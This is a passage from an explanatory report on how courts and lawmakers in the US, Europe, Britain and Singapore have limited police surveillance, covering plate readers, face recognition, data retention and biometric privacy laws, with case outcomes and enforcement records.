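The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and those who act on its behalf, so a shop that scans faces or a bank that measures typing does not carry out a search in the constitutional sense. Judges generally do not find a search when the owner of a private camera volunteers footage to police either. The owners of Norfolk's 43 other cameras shared their data voluntarily, but Davis did not decide *Schmidt* on that ground, because he found that the system as a whole revealed too little to count as a search.

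The law is less settled on data that the government buys. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police used legal orders to make companies hand over records. Officials can argue that buying data a broker sells to any customer is different, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for commercially available data. Kagan's opinion could support either side. One sentence refers to police who "demand" location records, but the holding refers to police who access them, which could include buying them.

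Even a broad reading of *Chatrie* might not protect the addresses that ICE buys from data brokers. The Court distinguished location records from bank records and did not overrule its 1976 decision on bank records. A home address also reveals much less than a record of someone's movements. A challenge might still succeed, since the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information, according to NC Criminal Law. But no Supreme Court decision yet requires a warrant for such purchases.

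Judges have also done little to limit the reuse of data the government already holds lawfully. They usually examine how an agency obtained information, and a second agency does not necessarily carry out a new search by receiving it. A person who gives an address to a tax office or a photograph to a passport office has therefore had to rely mainly on statutes for protection against new uses.

The Baltimore ruling may offer a way around this for location data. The city had already taken the photographs and ended the flights, but the court still treated police access to the remaining images as a search. If other courts applied that reasoning to plate readers, police would need a warrant or an exception each time they looked into a driver's past movements, even if the city had collected the records lawfully.

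## What limits have European and British courts set?

European judges hold that the state interferes with privacy as soon as it stores data about people's lives or makes a company store them, even if nobody ever looks at the data. Most of the judgment then concerns whether the state can justify the interference. American surveillance cases have often ended earlier, with a finding that police did not carry out a search, but European cases rarely end at that stage.

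The limits come from two legal texts. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, and people who lose in their national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states when they apply EU law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg interprets it.

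### Legality, necessity and proportionality

Under both texts, the state has to justify an interference on three grounds.

- Legality: a rule that people can find and understand allows the measure, and its scope does not depend on the will of the officials who apply it.
- Necessity: the measure serves an accepted aim, such as preventing crime, and a milder one would not do the job.
- Proportionality: the benefit is worth the harm to people's rights.

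Suppose police want to keep a record of every passing car for a year to catch car thieves. If only an unpublished memo allows this, the plan fails the legality test. If parliament has approved it, but 95 of every 100 useful searches use records less than a month old, a one-month limit would work nearly as well, and police would have to show why they need the other eleven months. If the remaining five searches help solve murders, judges must weigh those cases against keeping everyone's travel records for eleven more months.

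The Convention lists national security and crime prevention as accepted aims, so governments that cite them usually pass that part of the test easily. A grave threat can also justify a more serious intrusion. A security exemption can free a government from a rule altogether, but under the Convention it must still show that its rules are clear and its measure is proportionate. In the SyRI case, the judges accepted the Dutch government's aim of fighting fraud but ruled against it because of the means it used.

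### Bulk phone and internet records

In October 2020 the CJEU ruled on French and Belgian laws that made phone and internet companies keep traffic and location data on all their customers. These data show whom people contacted, when and from where, but not what they said. The case is named after La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that was one of the challengers.

In *La Quadrature du Net and Others*, the CJEU first confirmed that EU law applied, which is the basis of the dispute over Article 2(3) of the AI Act. A phone company must follow EU privacy law even when a government orders it to keep data for national security. If a state intercepts communications itself and imposes no duties on the companies, it is bound mainly by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

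The Court then matched the sensitivity of the data to the importance of the purpose.

| Data that companies may have to keep on everyone | Purpose that can justify it (2020) |
|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security |
| IP addresses, which identify an internet connection | National security, serious crime or serious threats to public security |
| Customers' names and contact details | Any crime |

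For traffic and location data, the threat must be "genuine and present or foreseeable". Each order must have a time limit, and a court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review it. Serious crime does not justify keeping everyone's records, so a government fighting it may order companies to keep data only on particular groups or places, such as airports or districts where serious crime is common.

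The Court also ruled that authorities may generally look at stored data only for the purpose that justified keeping them, or for a more important one. If companies keep location data because of a terrorist threat, police cannot use them to solve a burglary. In an Irish murder case in 2022, the Court confirmed that police could not use data kept for national security even to investigate serious crime. This rule is a stronger barrier to function creep than any that American courts have imposed, because it still applies after the state has lawfully obtained or stored the data.

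Governments nevertheless found a way to keep collecting data. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, decided in April 2021 that the terrorist threat was serious enough to justify general retention, and the government then ordered companies to keep the data for a year at a time. The CJEU had said that such retention must not become systematic, but it set no maximum number of renewals. A country that has suffered repeated attacks can nearly always point to a foreseeable threat, so an emergency measure can last for years without violating the letter of the ruling.

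The sanctions for unlawful data retention are also limited. According to the CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), national law decides whether prosecutors may use unlawfully retained data at trial. EU law requires judges to disregard such evidence only if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively. Police who lose the power to collect data may therefore still secure convictions with data they already have.

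### The 2024 piracy ruling

The next French case concerned people who share films and music illegally. Copyright holders collect these users' IP addresses and pass them to a public authority, which asks internet companies for the users' names. The authority sends warnings and can refer repeat offenders to prosecutors. Under the 2020 ruling, companies could keep everyone's IP addresses only for purposes at least as important as fighting serious crime, because an address can help reconstruct a person's whole browsing history.

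In April 2024 the full CJEU allowed the French system to continue, on conditions listed in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024). Companies must store names, IP addresses and traffic data separately, in a "genuinely watertight" way, so that nobody can combine them into a profile. Officials may use an IP address only to identify its holder and act against that person, and may not track what else the person does online. If someone keeps infringing copyright, officials need approval from a court or independent body before linking the person's name to the titles of the works. An outside body must also inspect the system regularly.

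With these safeguards, governments may require companies to keep IP addresses to fight any crime. The legal journal eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* calls this a partial departure from the Court's strict approach. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), named after the French authority, complains that the Court now allows mass access for petty purposes without a judge's prior review. Copyright infringement is indeed far less serious than terrorism, but the complaint about judges is only partly right, since repeat cases do need independent review.

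The condition on storage poses the larger risk because a judge can easily tell whether a law mentions serious crime, but only a technical inspection can establish whether a phone company keeps its databases apart. The ruling may also shape new legislation. In April 2025, EDRi expected the European Commission to propose a data retention law in 2026 (*CJEU saved the HADOPI*, 2025).

### The German test for a new purpose

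The CJEU ranks purposes by importance. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applies a more detailed test, which it set out in a 2016 judgment on the powers of the federal criminal police. When an agency wants to use data for a new purpose, judges ask whether it could lawfully have collected the data again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. German lawyers call this the hypothetical re-collection of data.

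Suppose police tap a kidnapping suspect's phone, which the law allows only for serious crimes. They overhear that one of his friends is planning an armed robbery and that another is claiming a little too much housing benefit. They may pass the first recording to the robbery squad, because they could have tapped a phone to stop the robbery, but they may not pass the second to the benefits office, because the law would not have allowed a tap for that.

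The new purpose must be weighty enough to justify such a tap, but police need less evidence than they would for a new one. A specific lead in the data is enough. But for recordings made inside homes and data from hacked computers, the court requires the same degree of danger as for the original collection.

This test works well for data that are hard to obtain lawfully. It protects data such as home addresses much less, because the state may demand them for many reasons, so few new uses would fail the test. It also doesn't cover what police can learn by combining records they already hold lawfully.

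The court addressed that problem on February 16, 2023, in a case about police data-analysis software. Police in the state of Hesse used hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir's software, to search and link their databases thousands of times a year. Hamburg had passed a law similar to Hesse's but was not yet using it. Both states' laws allowed police to analyze data in justified individual cases to prevent listed serious crimes.

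The court held that these provisions were unconstitutional. The rules on using data for a new purpose still applied, but the judges found them insufficient because software can produce new knowledge about a person that no single record contains. The software can also draw in witnesses, victims and others who have only had contact with police. The analysis was therefore a further interference with people's rights, and the law had to set the level of danger that would justify it.

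The judges ruled that if a law lets police analyze almost any data by almost any method, police must have specific signs of a danger to something as important as life or liberty. Lawmakers can set a lower threshold if they restrict the data and methods.

Hamburg's provision became void immediately, so the state lost a power it had not yet used. The court let Hesse continue under temporary restrictions until the end of September 2023. Hesse's parliament rewrote the law that summer, and the state's police kept using the software under tighter rules.

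### A face search for a peaceful protester

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, a messaging app, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration.

In *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided in July 2023, the Strasbourg court ruled that using face recognition against Glukhin was incompatible with a democratic society under the rule of law, because the technology was so intrusive, his offense was minor and he had endangered nobody. The Russian government had not clearly denied using face recognition, and the judges inferred that police had used it both to identify him from the pictures and to find him in the metro. They strongly doubted that Russian law was precise enough, but decided the case on the ground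 that using the technology was unnecessary.

The judgment did not forbid face recognition in general, and it had no visible effect in Moscow. Russia had ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022 and does not carry out new judgments. The case matters more in countries still bound by the Convention. In Hungary, for example, police may run face searches for people who join a banned march, which is also a minor and usually peaceful offense.

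### *Bridges* and the limits of watchlists

British courts have considered live face recognition twice. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after it used the cameras near him in Cardiff, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force's rules failed the legality test because they did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. One watchlist category, "other persons where intelligence is required", could have included almost anyone. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check its software for racial and sex bias.

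Bridges lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The court considered the effect on him negligible because the software deleted his data almost instantly, and it held that scanning many other people did not give that effect more weight. On this reasoning, scanning a million people is barely harder to justify than scanning a thousand. Under the London Metropolitan Police's own policy, however, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

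The judgment led to better rules but did not end the use of live face recognition. South Wales Police resumed using it, and by 2025 the force was lending staff and equipment to the Home Office for the trial at Holyhead.

### The challenge to London's policy

In February 2024 a police camera near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. The brother was wanted for breaking his bail conditions after allegedly injuring Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued that May.

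The Metropolitan Police had already decided to review its policy and published a new one in September 2024. It settled the claim about the old policy and paid Thompson. The case continued over the new policy, which allows live face recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will appear.

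The dispute was mainly about crime hotspots. Police divide London into hexagons with sides of 200 meters. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for its police district. Police may also place cameras on access routes within about 300 meters.

Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, estimated for the claimants that police could use the cameras in 85 percent of the force's area. After police objected to his method, he calculated 62 percent. The 300-meter margin helps explain how a rule about the top quarter can apply to so much of the area. Each hexagon covers about 0.10 square kilometers, and adding 300 meters on every side increases that to about 0.75 square kilometers.

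The judges dismissed the claim on April 21, 2026, and refused to admit Utley's reports. Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that the legal question was whether officers could choose places on a whim, which the share of London covered by the rules did not answer. The policy limited each deployment's purpose, watchlist and location, and required a senior officer to find it proportionate. A challenge to legality can therefore force police to write clear rules, but those rules may still permit very wide use.

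The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this left significant questions unanswered. Carlo also feared that police would upgrade ordinary CCTV cameras to recognize faces. The judges would consider only the present policy, so they could not stop an expansion that police had not yet announced. If the force later rewrites its policy, opponents will have to sue again. The CJEU set a stricter standard for phone records in 2020, when it required binding legislation.

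The evidence on errors favored the police. In tests, the software wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Police have since raised the match threshold, and they recorded 12 false alerts between January 1 and October 10, 2025. These figures weaken the argument that the software is too inaccurate, but not the objection that police scan huge numbers of people who are not suspected of anything.

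Police use of facial recognition has grown since the ruling. The force planned to put cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The same article reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in the Croydon pilot, or about 2,700 for each of the 173 arrests. In November, 100 officers were testing handheld facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). The claimants have been raising money for an appeal.

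### Air passenger records

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data on every passenger who flies into or out of the EU to a special unit in the country concerned. The data include names and payment details. Software checks the data against police databases and against criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. Member states may extend the system to flights within the EU, and Belgium also extended it to sea travel.

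The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights group, challenged Belgium's law. In June 2022 the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it so narrowly that states had to cut back what they did under it.

- Flights within the EU: a state may cover all of them only when it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise it must select particular routes, airports or travel patterns.
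- Storage: the directive allowed five years for everyone. After the first six months, states may keep data only on passengers whom objective evidence links to terrorism or serious crime.
- Software: it may not change its own criteria without human involvement, and a person must check every match before police receive it.

The Court left the core of the system in place, so airlines still send records on everyone who enters or leaves the EU by air. The AI Act may weaken the Court's limit on self-learning software, because it allows police to use such software if they meet the Act's requirements. But the Court's stricter rule may still prevail, since the Act does not override data protection law.

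*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) criticizes the Court for ignoring how rare terrorists are among passengers. It cites an estimate that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 people a year in the EU, which implies about 500 million passengers. As with live face recognition in a crowd, most of the people flagged would be innocent. The accuracy figure is assumed because the real figures are secret. Human checks should remove many of these errors before police act, but someone must first examine the records of each person flagged.

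The researchers also asked 1,550 adults in Finland how many false matches they would accept for the sake of safety. On average, their answers implied that they would tolerate a rate of 14.7 percent for air travel and 9.7 percent for sea travel. At the first rate, screening 500 million air passengers a year would flag about 73 million innocent people, and respondents probably did not have such a large number in mind.

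Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' high trust in the authorities may explain the result, or that people find it hard to take account of harm to others. They argue that judging surveillance by its effect on individual rights can overlook its total harm. The same criticism applies to the Court of Appeal's reasoning in *Bridges*. The lower figure for sea travel shows that people who accept a system in one setting may still object to its use in another.

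## Which statutory limits have held?

Courts usually judge a surveillance program after it has started, but lawmakers can limit one in advance. Lawmakers can order police to delete data, forbid them to share it, give people a right to sue, close a database to new uses or ban a technology. How well these limits have held depends on how often agencies have broken them, whether anyone has enforced them, and whether lawmakers have later loosened them. Breach counts are hard to compare, because a law that makes agencies check their logs will turn up more violations than one that does not.

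### Three minutes in New Hampshire

New Hampshire banned automated plate scanners in 2007. In 2014, supporters tried to lift the ban and offered to keep plate data for only three minutes. Vermont Public's *No License Plate Readers In New Hampshire, Lawmakers Rule* (2014) reported that the state House refused and voted 214–135 not to take up the issue again that year. In 2016 the legislature allowed the scanners on nearly the same terms.

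Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, police must destroy each plate record within three minutes and may not send it anywhere. They can keep a record longer if, for example, it led to an arrest or helped find a missing person's car. The attorney general may audit any device and can ask a court to bar an agency that repeatedly breaks the rules from using scanners.

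New Hampshire's list of permitted purposes for plate readers is broad. Its nine entries include suspended registrations, motor vehicle violations and "case-specific criminal investigative surveillance". The list alone would not prevent much function creep, so the deletion rule matters more. A reader that photographs 1,000 plates an hour around the clock holds about 50 records at a time under New Hampshire's three-minute rule, but would hold 504,000 under a 21-day rule. Nobody in another state can search New Hampshire's records for a car that drove past an hour ago, because the record has been deleted.

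The rule hinders investigations. Two of the nine purposes are finding vehicles connected with major crimes and vehicles near a recent crime, but after three minutes police have no record of who drove by. Detectives in Denver or London would consider that a serious loss.

A 2024 bill, described in New Hampshire General Court's *SB428 (2024) Detail* (2024), would have extended the limit on keeping license plate scans from three minutes to 180 days. That change would have been enough to turn a tool for checking plates against a list into an archive of people's movements, even though the bill kept the nine permitted purposes and the ban on other uses. The Senate sent the bill for further study.

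New Hampshire's scanner rules were due to expire on January 1, 2027, but the legislature removed that date in 2026. New Hampshire General Court's *HB1059* (2026) records committee votes of 15–0 and 5–0, and the governor signed the act in May. Expiry dates usually protect the public by ending a power unless lawmakers renew it, as with the French video trial. This one would have ended the safeguards too, so removing it kept the limit in place.

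The three-minute rule has not been loosened in ten years. There is less evidence on whether police have followed it. No violation on the scale of those in other states has become widely known, but New Hampshire is small, and its definition of a scanner covers only devices that an officer operates from a vehicle. A separate state law generally forbids the government to use cameras to identify vehicles on public roads, so police there have fewer chances to break the rule than police who run hundreds of fixed cameras.

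### Twenty-one days in Virginia

Virginia allows longer storage but for narrower purposes. Since July 2025, police there have had to delete plate data after 21 days unless it is part of an investigation or court case. They may search it only when they reasonably suspect a crime, or to find people who are missing, endangered or linked to human trafficking. They may receive alerts for these people, wanted people, stolen cars and stolen plates. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* makes willful misuse a misdemeanor and bars prosecutors from using evidence that police obtained by breaking the main rules.

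Many agencies did not comply at first. The Virginia State Crime Commission, which advises the legislature, surveyed them twice, and *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns* (Cline, 2026) reported the second set of results.

| What agencies reported | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| No policy on plate readers | 26 | 6 |
| Keeping data longer than 21 days | 33 | 7 |
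| Continuous sharing with police outside Virginia | 20 | 4 |

About 70 percent of agencies answered the first survey and nearly all answered the second, so the improvement is probably real. But police were reporting on themselves, and the commission's staff could not tell whether agencies followed every part of the law.

The list of purposes has been harder to enforce than the deletion rule. Officers must record a specific purpose for each search, including the type of offense, and a call or case number if there is one. WHRO's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. 'Why?' isn't always clear* (2026), an analysis of 200,000 searches from the law's first months, found entries such as "T", "inv" and "suspicious". On the day the law took effect, Norfolk officers ran nearly 900 searches for one car whose driver had hit an officer while fleeing. They had a legitimate reason to look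 for the car, but the reasons they entered included "stolen", "NPD" and "123".

Police have faced few penalties for unauthorized use. Agencies reported about 20 incidents, and prosecutors brought two criminal charges. Charges are a weak deterrent when they follow only about one in ten violations that agencies themselves admit. One critic told WHRO (2025) that the law relies on local police to investigate themselves.

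Leniency is easier to understand when officers shared data to help investigate crimes. More than half of the agencies' acknowledged sharing violations seem to have involved federal or out-of-state police investigating crimes, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia Crime Commission backs letting police share license plate reader data* (2026). After a shooting at Old Dominion University, a Smithfield police officer gave Flock data to the FBI without the required court order, and the local prosecutor declined to charge the officer. The City of Richmond's *Routine ALPR Audit Identifies Single Policy Violation* (2026) reports that a police audit found a sergeant had broken the rules while helping the FBI with a homicide case.

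At a November 2026 meeting, the commission recommended stricter penalties and a new exemption. Officers who broke the sharing rules would lose their certification, and agencies would pay $5,000 for each record they shared improperly. But police could share data with federal and out-of-state agencies without a court order if there were an imminent threat of bodily harm. Scott Surovell, the Virginia Senate's majority leader, noted that deciding what counts as an emergency can be complicated. The EU AI Act addresses this problem by requiring police to request approval within 24 hours of an urgent face search, and Virginia could require something similar for shared plate data.

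The legislature has not yet voted on these proposals. Two senators want to go further and ban plate readers statewide, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia lawmakers push statewide ban on license plate readers* (2026).

### Sharing bans in California and Illinois

A 2015 California law lets public agencies share license plate data only with other public agencies, which the state's attorney general interprets as agencies in California. Since 2024, Illinois has instead limited the purpose of sharing by barring its police from providing plate data for enforcing abortion bans or immigration law. California's limit should be easier to check, because a log shows which department ran a search but depends on the officer to record why.

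Agencies broke both laws on a large scale, as the San Francisco and Danville cases showed. In each state the breaches were discovered through logs, because police do not tell drivers about searches and the officers who run them have little reason to report a violation.

Even a careful check of the logs can miss a breach. San Francisco's 299 improper searches made up 0.005 percent of the year's total, or one in 20,000, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. An auditor who drew 1,000 searches at random would have had only about a 5 percent chance of finding even one of them. Looking for patterns works better, such as an intermediary that runs searches for other agencies. Each improper search also went to between 531 and 763 other law enforcement agencies, so hundreds of logs already held the evidence when San Francisco's police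 found it.

A Flock spokesperson told KTVU that the discovery showed accountability working as designed, although the searches had gone on for about a year.

Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias ordered an audit in June 2025, after news reports about the Texas abortion search. According to Illinois Times, the audit found 262 immigration searches through cameras in Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb. It also found that US Customs and Border Protection had obtained Illinois data. Flock then paused a pilot program with federal agencies nationwide, which is more than most court cases on plate readers have achieved. The company denied breaking the law.

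People harmed by a violation of California's law can also sue for at least $2,500 in damages. In February 2026 lawyers filed a class action that accuses Flock of illegally sharing California drivers' data with out-of-state and federal agencies. The attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for sharing data outside the state. That same month Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have set a general retention limit, which California's law still lacks.

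Virginia's law requires detailed logs but makes outside oversight harder by exempting them from public records requests. WHRO's journalists could study Virginia's searches only because Mecklenburg County had released logs. If agencies withhold their logs, the public has to depend on the agencies' own reports, which led to two charges.

### The right to sue under Illinois's biometric law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, iris scans and scans of the face or hand. A company must get written consent before it collects them and publish a schedule for deleting them, and it may not sell them. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs do not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself, so a family could sue an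 amusement park for taking a teenager's thumbprint without consent.

Lawyers then filed a large number of class actions, and several ended in major settlements.

| Company | Biometric data in dispute | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Face templates made from users' photos | $650 million |
| Google | Face grouping in Google Photos | $100 million |
| TikTok | Face data from users' videos | $92 million |
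| BNSF Railway | Truck drivers' fingerprints | $75 million, after a jury had awarded $228 million |
| Clearview AI | Face templates made from photos on the web | A 23 percent stake in the company |

The law limited the police indirectly, by restricting what Clearview could sell them. Clearview sells police access to a face-search database built from billions of online photos. In a separate 2022 settlement with the ACLU, the company agreed to stop selling access to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to any organization in Illinois, including the police.

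Illinois's law has no exemption for preventing theft or fraud, so a shop there needs written consent before scanning even a suspected thief's face. This makes a secret watchlist like Rite Aid's very risky in Illinois. But the law does not apply to government agencies, to contractors while they work for state or local government, or to financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Judges have applied the last exemption to more than banks. Students sued Northwestern and DePaul universities over software that scanned their faces during online exams, and federal judges dismissed the lawsuits because universities that handle student loans count as financial institutions.

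Employers objected most to the size of the damages. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that every scan is a separate violation. A worker who scanned a finger four times a day for 250 days a year would have 2,000 violations after two years, worth $2 million at the lower rate. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The court suggested that lawmakers review the issue, and in August 2024 they limited each person to a single recovery for repeated scans by the same method, so the same worker could now claim $1,000 at the lower rate.

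The amendment weakened the penalty but kept the consent rule and the right to sue. Companies still have reason to fear a class action, since $1,000 for each of 100,000 customers comes to $100 million. Critics can reasonably say that the law needed correcting because it threatened to bankrupt employers over time clocks, and that claimants receive modest sums, such as the roughly $400 each that Facebook users got.

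Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general sue. The first lawsuit came 13 years later, in 2022, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled it for $1.4 billion in 2024.

### City bans on face recognition

In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. The ban also covers information from anyone else's face recognition system, which should prevent police from asking a neighboring force to run a search. But The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which produced a match. A police spokesperson said the requests had broken the ordinance, but the city imposed no consequences on the department.

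After the 2020 ban in Austin, Texas, the city's police received results from at least 13 searches that a neighboring department ran, according to the same report, and some produced matches. These numbers are small compared with the thousands of searches some forces run each year, so the bans probably prevented many searches, but they had no one to enforce them when officers looked for help elsewhere.

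The New Orleans city council banned face recognition in December 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022 so that police could use the technology to look for suspects in violent crimes. Trained examiners at a state center had to run those searches, and police had to report them to the council. Meanwhile Project NOLA, a private nonprofit, was building its own network of cameras, some of which compared passers-by with a watchlist in real time. The Washington Post found in 2025 that for two years the group had sent alerts directly to officers' phones. Project NOLA said its cameras had contributed to at least 34 arrests. Police did not include the alerts in their required reports, and Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025.

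The New Orleans ordinance was meant to control whom police identify and how. An alert on an officer's phone defeats that aim whoever owns the camera, even though the police could say that they had not operated any live cameras themselves. When the practice became public, a council member proposed to allow live face recognition openly, which would have legalized the function creep after the fact.

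Portland, Oregon, went further than either city. In 2020 it banned face recognition by its own bureaus and, from January 2021, by private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. People can still unlock their own phones with their faces. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 for each day it lasted, whichever is more. The ban has no security exemption, so a shop cannot use face recognition to look for a violent customer. It is hard to tell how well businesses comply, because customers cannot see whether a camera is matching faces and nobody has to report it.

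### Data that police may not touch

Germany has charged trucks for using its highways since 2005. The system records where trucks travel, and cameras over the road photograph passing vehicles to catch drivers who do not pay. The toll law allows the operator to use these data only for tolls and expressly rules out handing them over, using them or seizing them under any other law.

In 2003, while Germany's truck toll system was still being prepared, a court in Gummersbach ordered the operator to give investigators data on a stolen truck. Parliament then tightened the wording of the ban on sharing toll data so that prosecutors could not use their general powers to demand it. Interior Minister Wolfgang Schäuble called for access in cases of serious crime in 2005. Calls for access resumed in 2017, after investigators used Austrian toll data to find the truck driver who had murdered a jogger in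 the German town of Endingen. Parliament kept the ban both times.

The Endingen case is the strongest argument against the German rule. The killer had also killed a student in Austria in 2014, and toll records there helped connect him with both crimes. If Germany opened its toll data only for murder cases, few people would object to the first searches. But the toll cameras would then serve a second purpose, and later governments could lengthen the list of crimes. German lawmakers chose to lose some evidence to avoid that.

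Singapore made a similar promise but had no similar law to back it. Its TraceTogether app and tokens, introduced in 2020, recorded which people had been near each other. The government said it would use the data only to trace COVID-19 infections. In January 2021, when more than four million people had joined, a minister told parliament that police could demand the data under the Criminal Procedure Code. Police had already done so in a murder investigation.

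After public anger, parliament passed a law within a month that limited police use of the data to investigating seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The law was stricter than the code but looser than the original promise. When the program wound down in early 2023, the government deleted the data, except the records from the murder case.

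Germany and Singapore differ mainly in legal drafting. Police usually have a general power to demand evidence from anyone. Germany's toll law overrides that power, but Singapore's promise did not, because a privacy notice binds only the agency that publishes it.

### Cities that canceled their cameras

Some American cities have removed their plate readers instead of relying on rules to limit them. Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing over Norfolk's and San Jose's readers, counted 284 local governments that canceled plate-reader contracts or declined to renew them between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026. The count leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched vendors. It may be slightly too high, since Newburgh, New York, is listed in both September and October for what looks like the same decision.

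The pace of cancellations rose sharply in 2026. Michigan Public (2026) counted at least 30 cancellations or deactivations by February. Secure Justice recorded 90 terminations in August alone, four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot. But Flock has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, so the 284 cancellations are roughly 6 percent of its police customers.

Some cities and counties canceled their Flock contracts for reasons other than privacy. Hewitt and Stephens County in Texas canceled after they lost state money, and Panama City and Live Oak in Florida canceled after the state banned the cameras from land along its highways. Los Angeles police announced in July that they would not renew because of a dispute over who owns the data, but they were still negotiating with Flock in September (The Record, *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest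 impact*, 2026). Hutto, Texas, was worried that partner agencies did not have to follow its police department's rules when they used Hutto's data.

Each new member makes a shared network more valuable to police elsewhere, so cancellations can also weaken it for those who remain. Richmond's mayor said the cameras had become "less useful" because other local governments had stopped using them.

Canceling a contract stops new collection more completely than any deletion rule, but it is the easiest limit to reverse. A council can sign a new contract at its next meeting, and a city's decision does not bind its neighbors. The city of Newburgh ended its contract, but the surrounding town of Newburgh kept its cameras. El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras and tried to make the decision last by prohibiting officials from installing new ones without the council's approval.

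### Design features and outcomes

Most of these laws combine several features, so their outcomes cannot be confidently credited to any one of them. The table shows the record for each.

| Design feature | Where lawmakers used it | Breaches and enforcement | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data not kept | New Hampshire: three minutes. Virginia: 21 days | New Hampshire: no widely known breach. Virginia: agencies over the limit fell from 33 to 7 | New Hampshire shelved a 180-day limit and made its rule permanent |
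| Outside audit | Illinois plate data | Found illegal immigration searches; Flock paused its federal pilot | None that loosened the ban |
| Right to sue | Illinois biometric law; Portland's private ban; California plate data | Illinois: settlements of up to $650 million. Portland: compliance hard to see. California: class action pending | Illinois cut damages in 2024 but kept the right |
| Closed list of purposes | German tolls; Virginia; Singapore from 2021 | Germany: police shut out. Virginia: vague search reasons, two charges | Germany refused to add crimes; a Virginia commission wants an emergency exception |
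| Expiry date | French video trial; New Hampshire scanner rules; Singapore's tracing program | Singapore deleted nearly all the data when the program ended | France postponed its date; New Hampshire removed a date that would have ended its safeguards |
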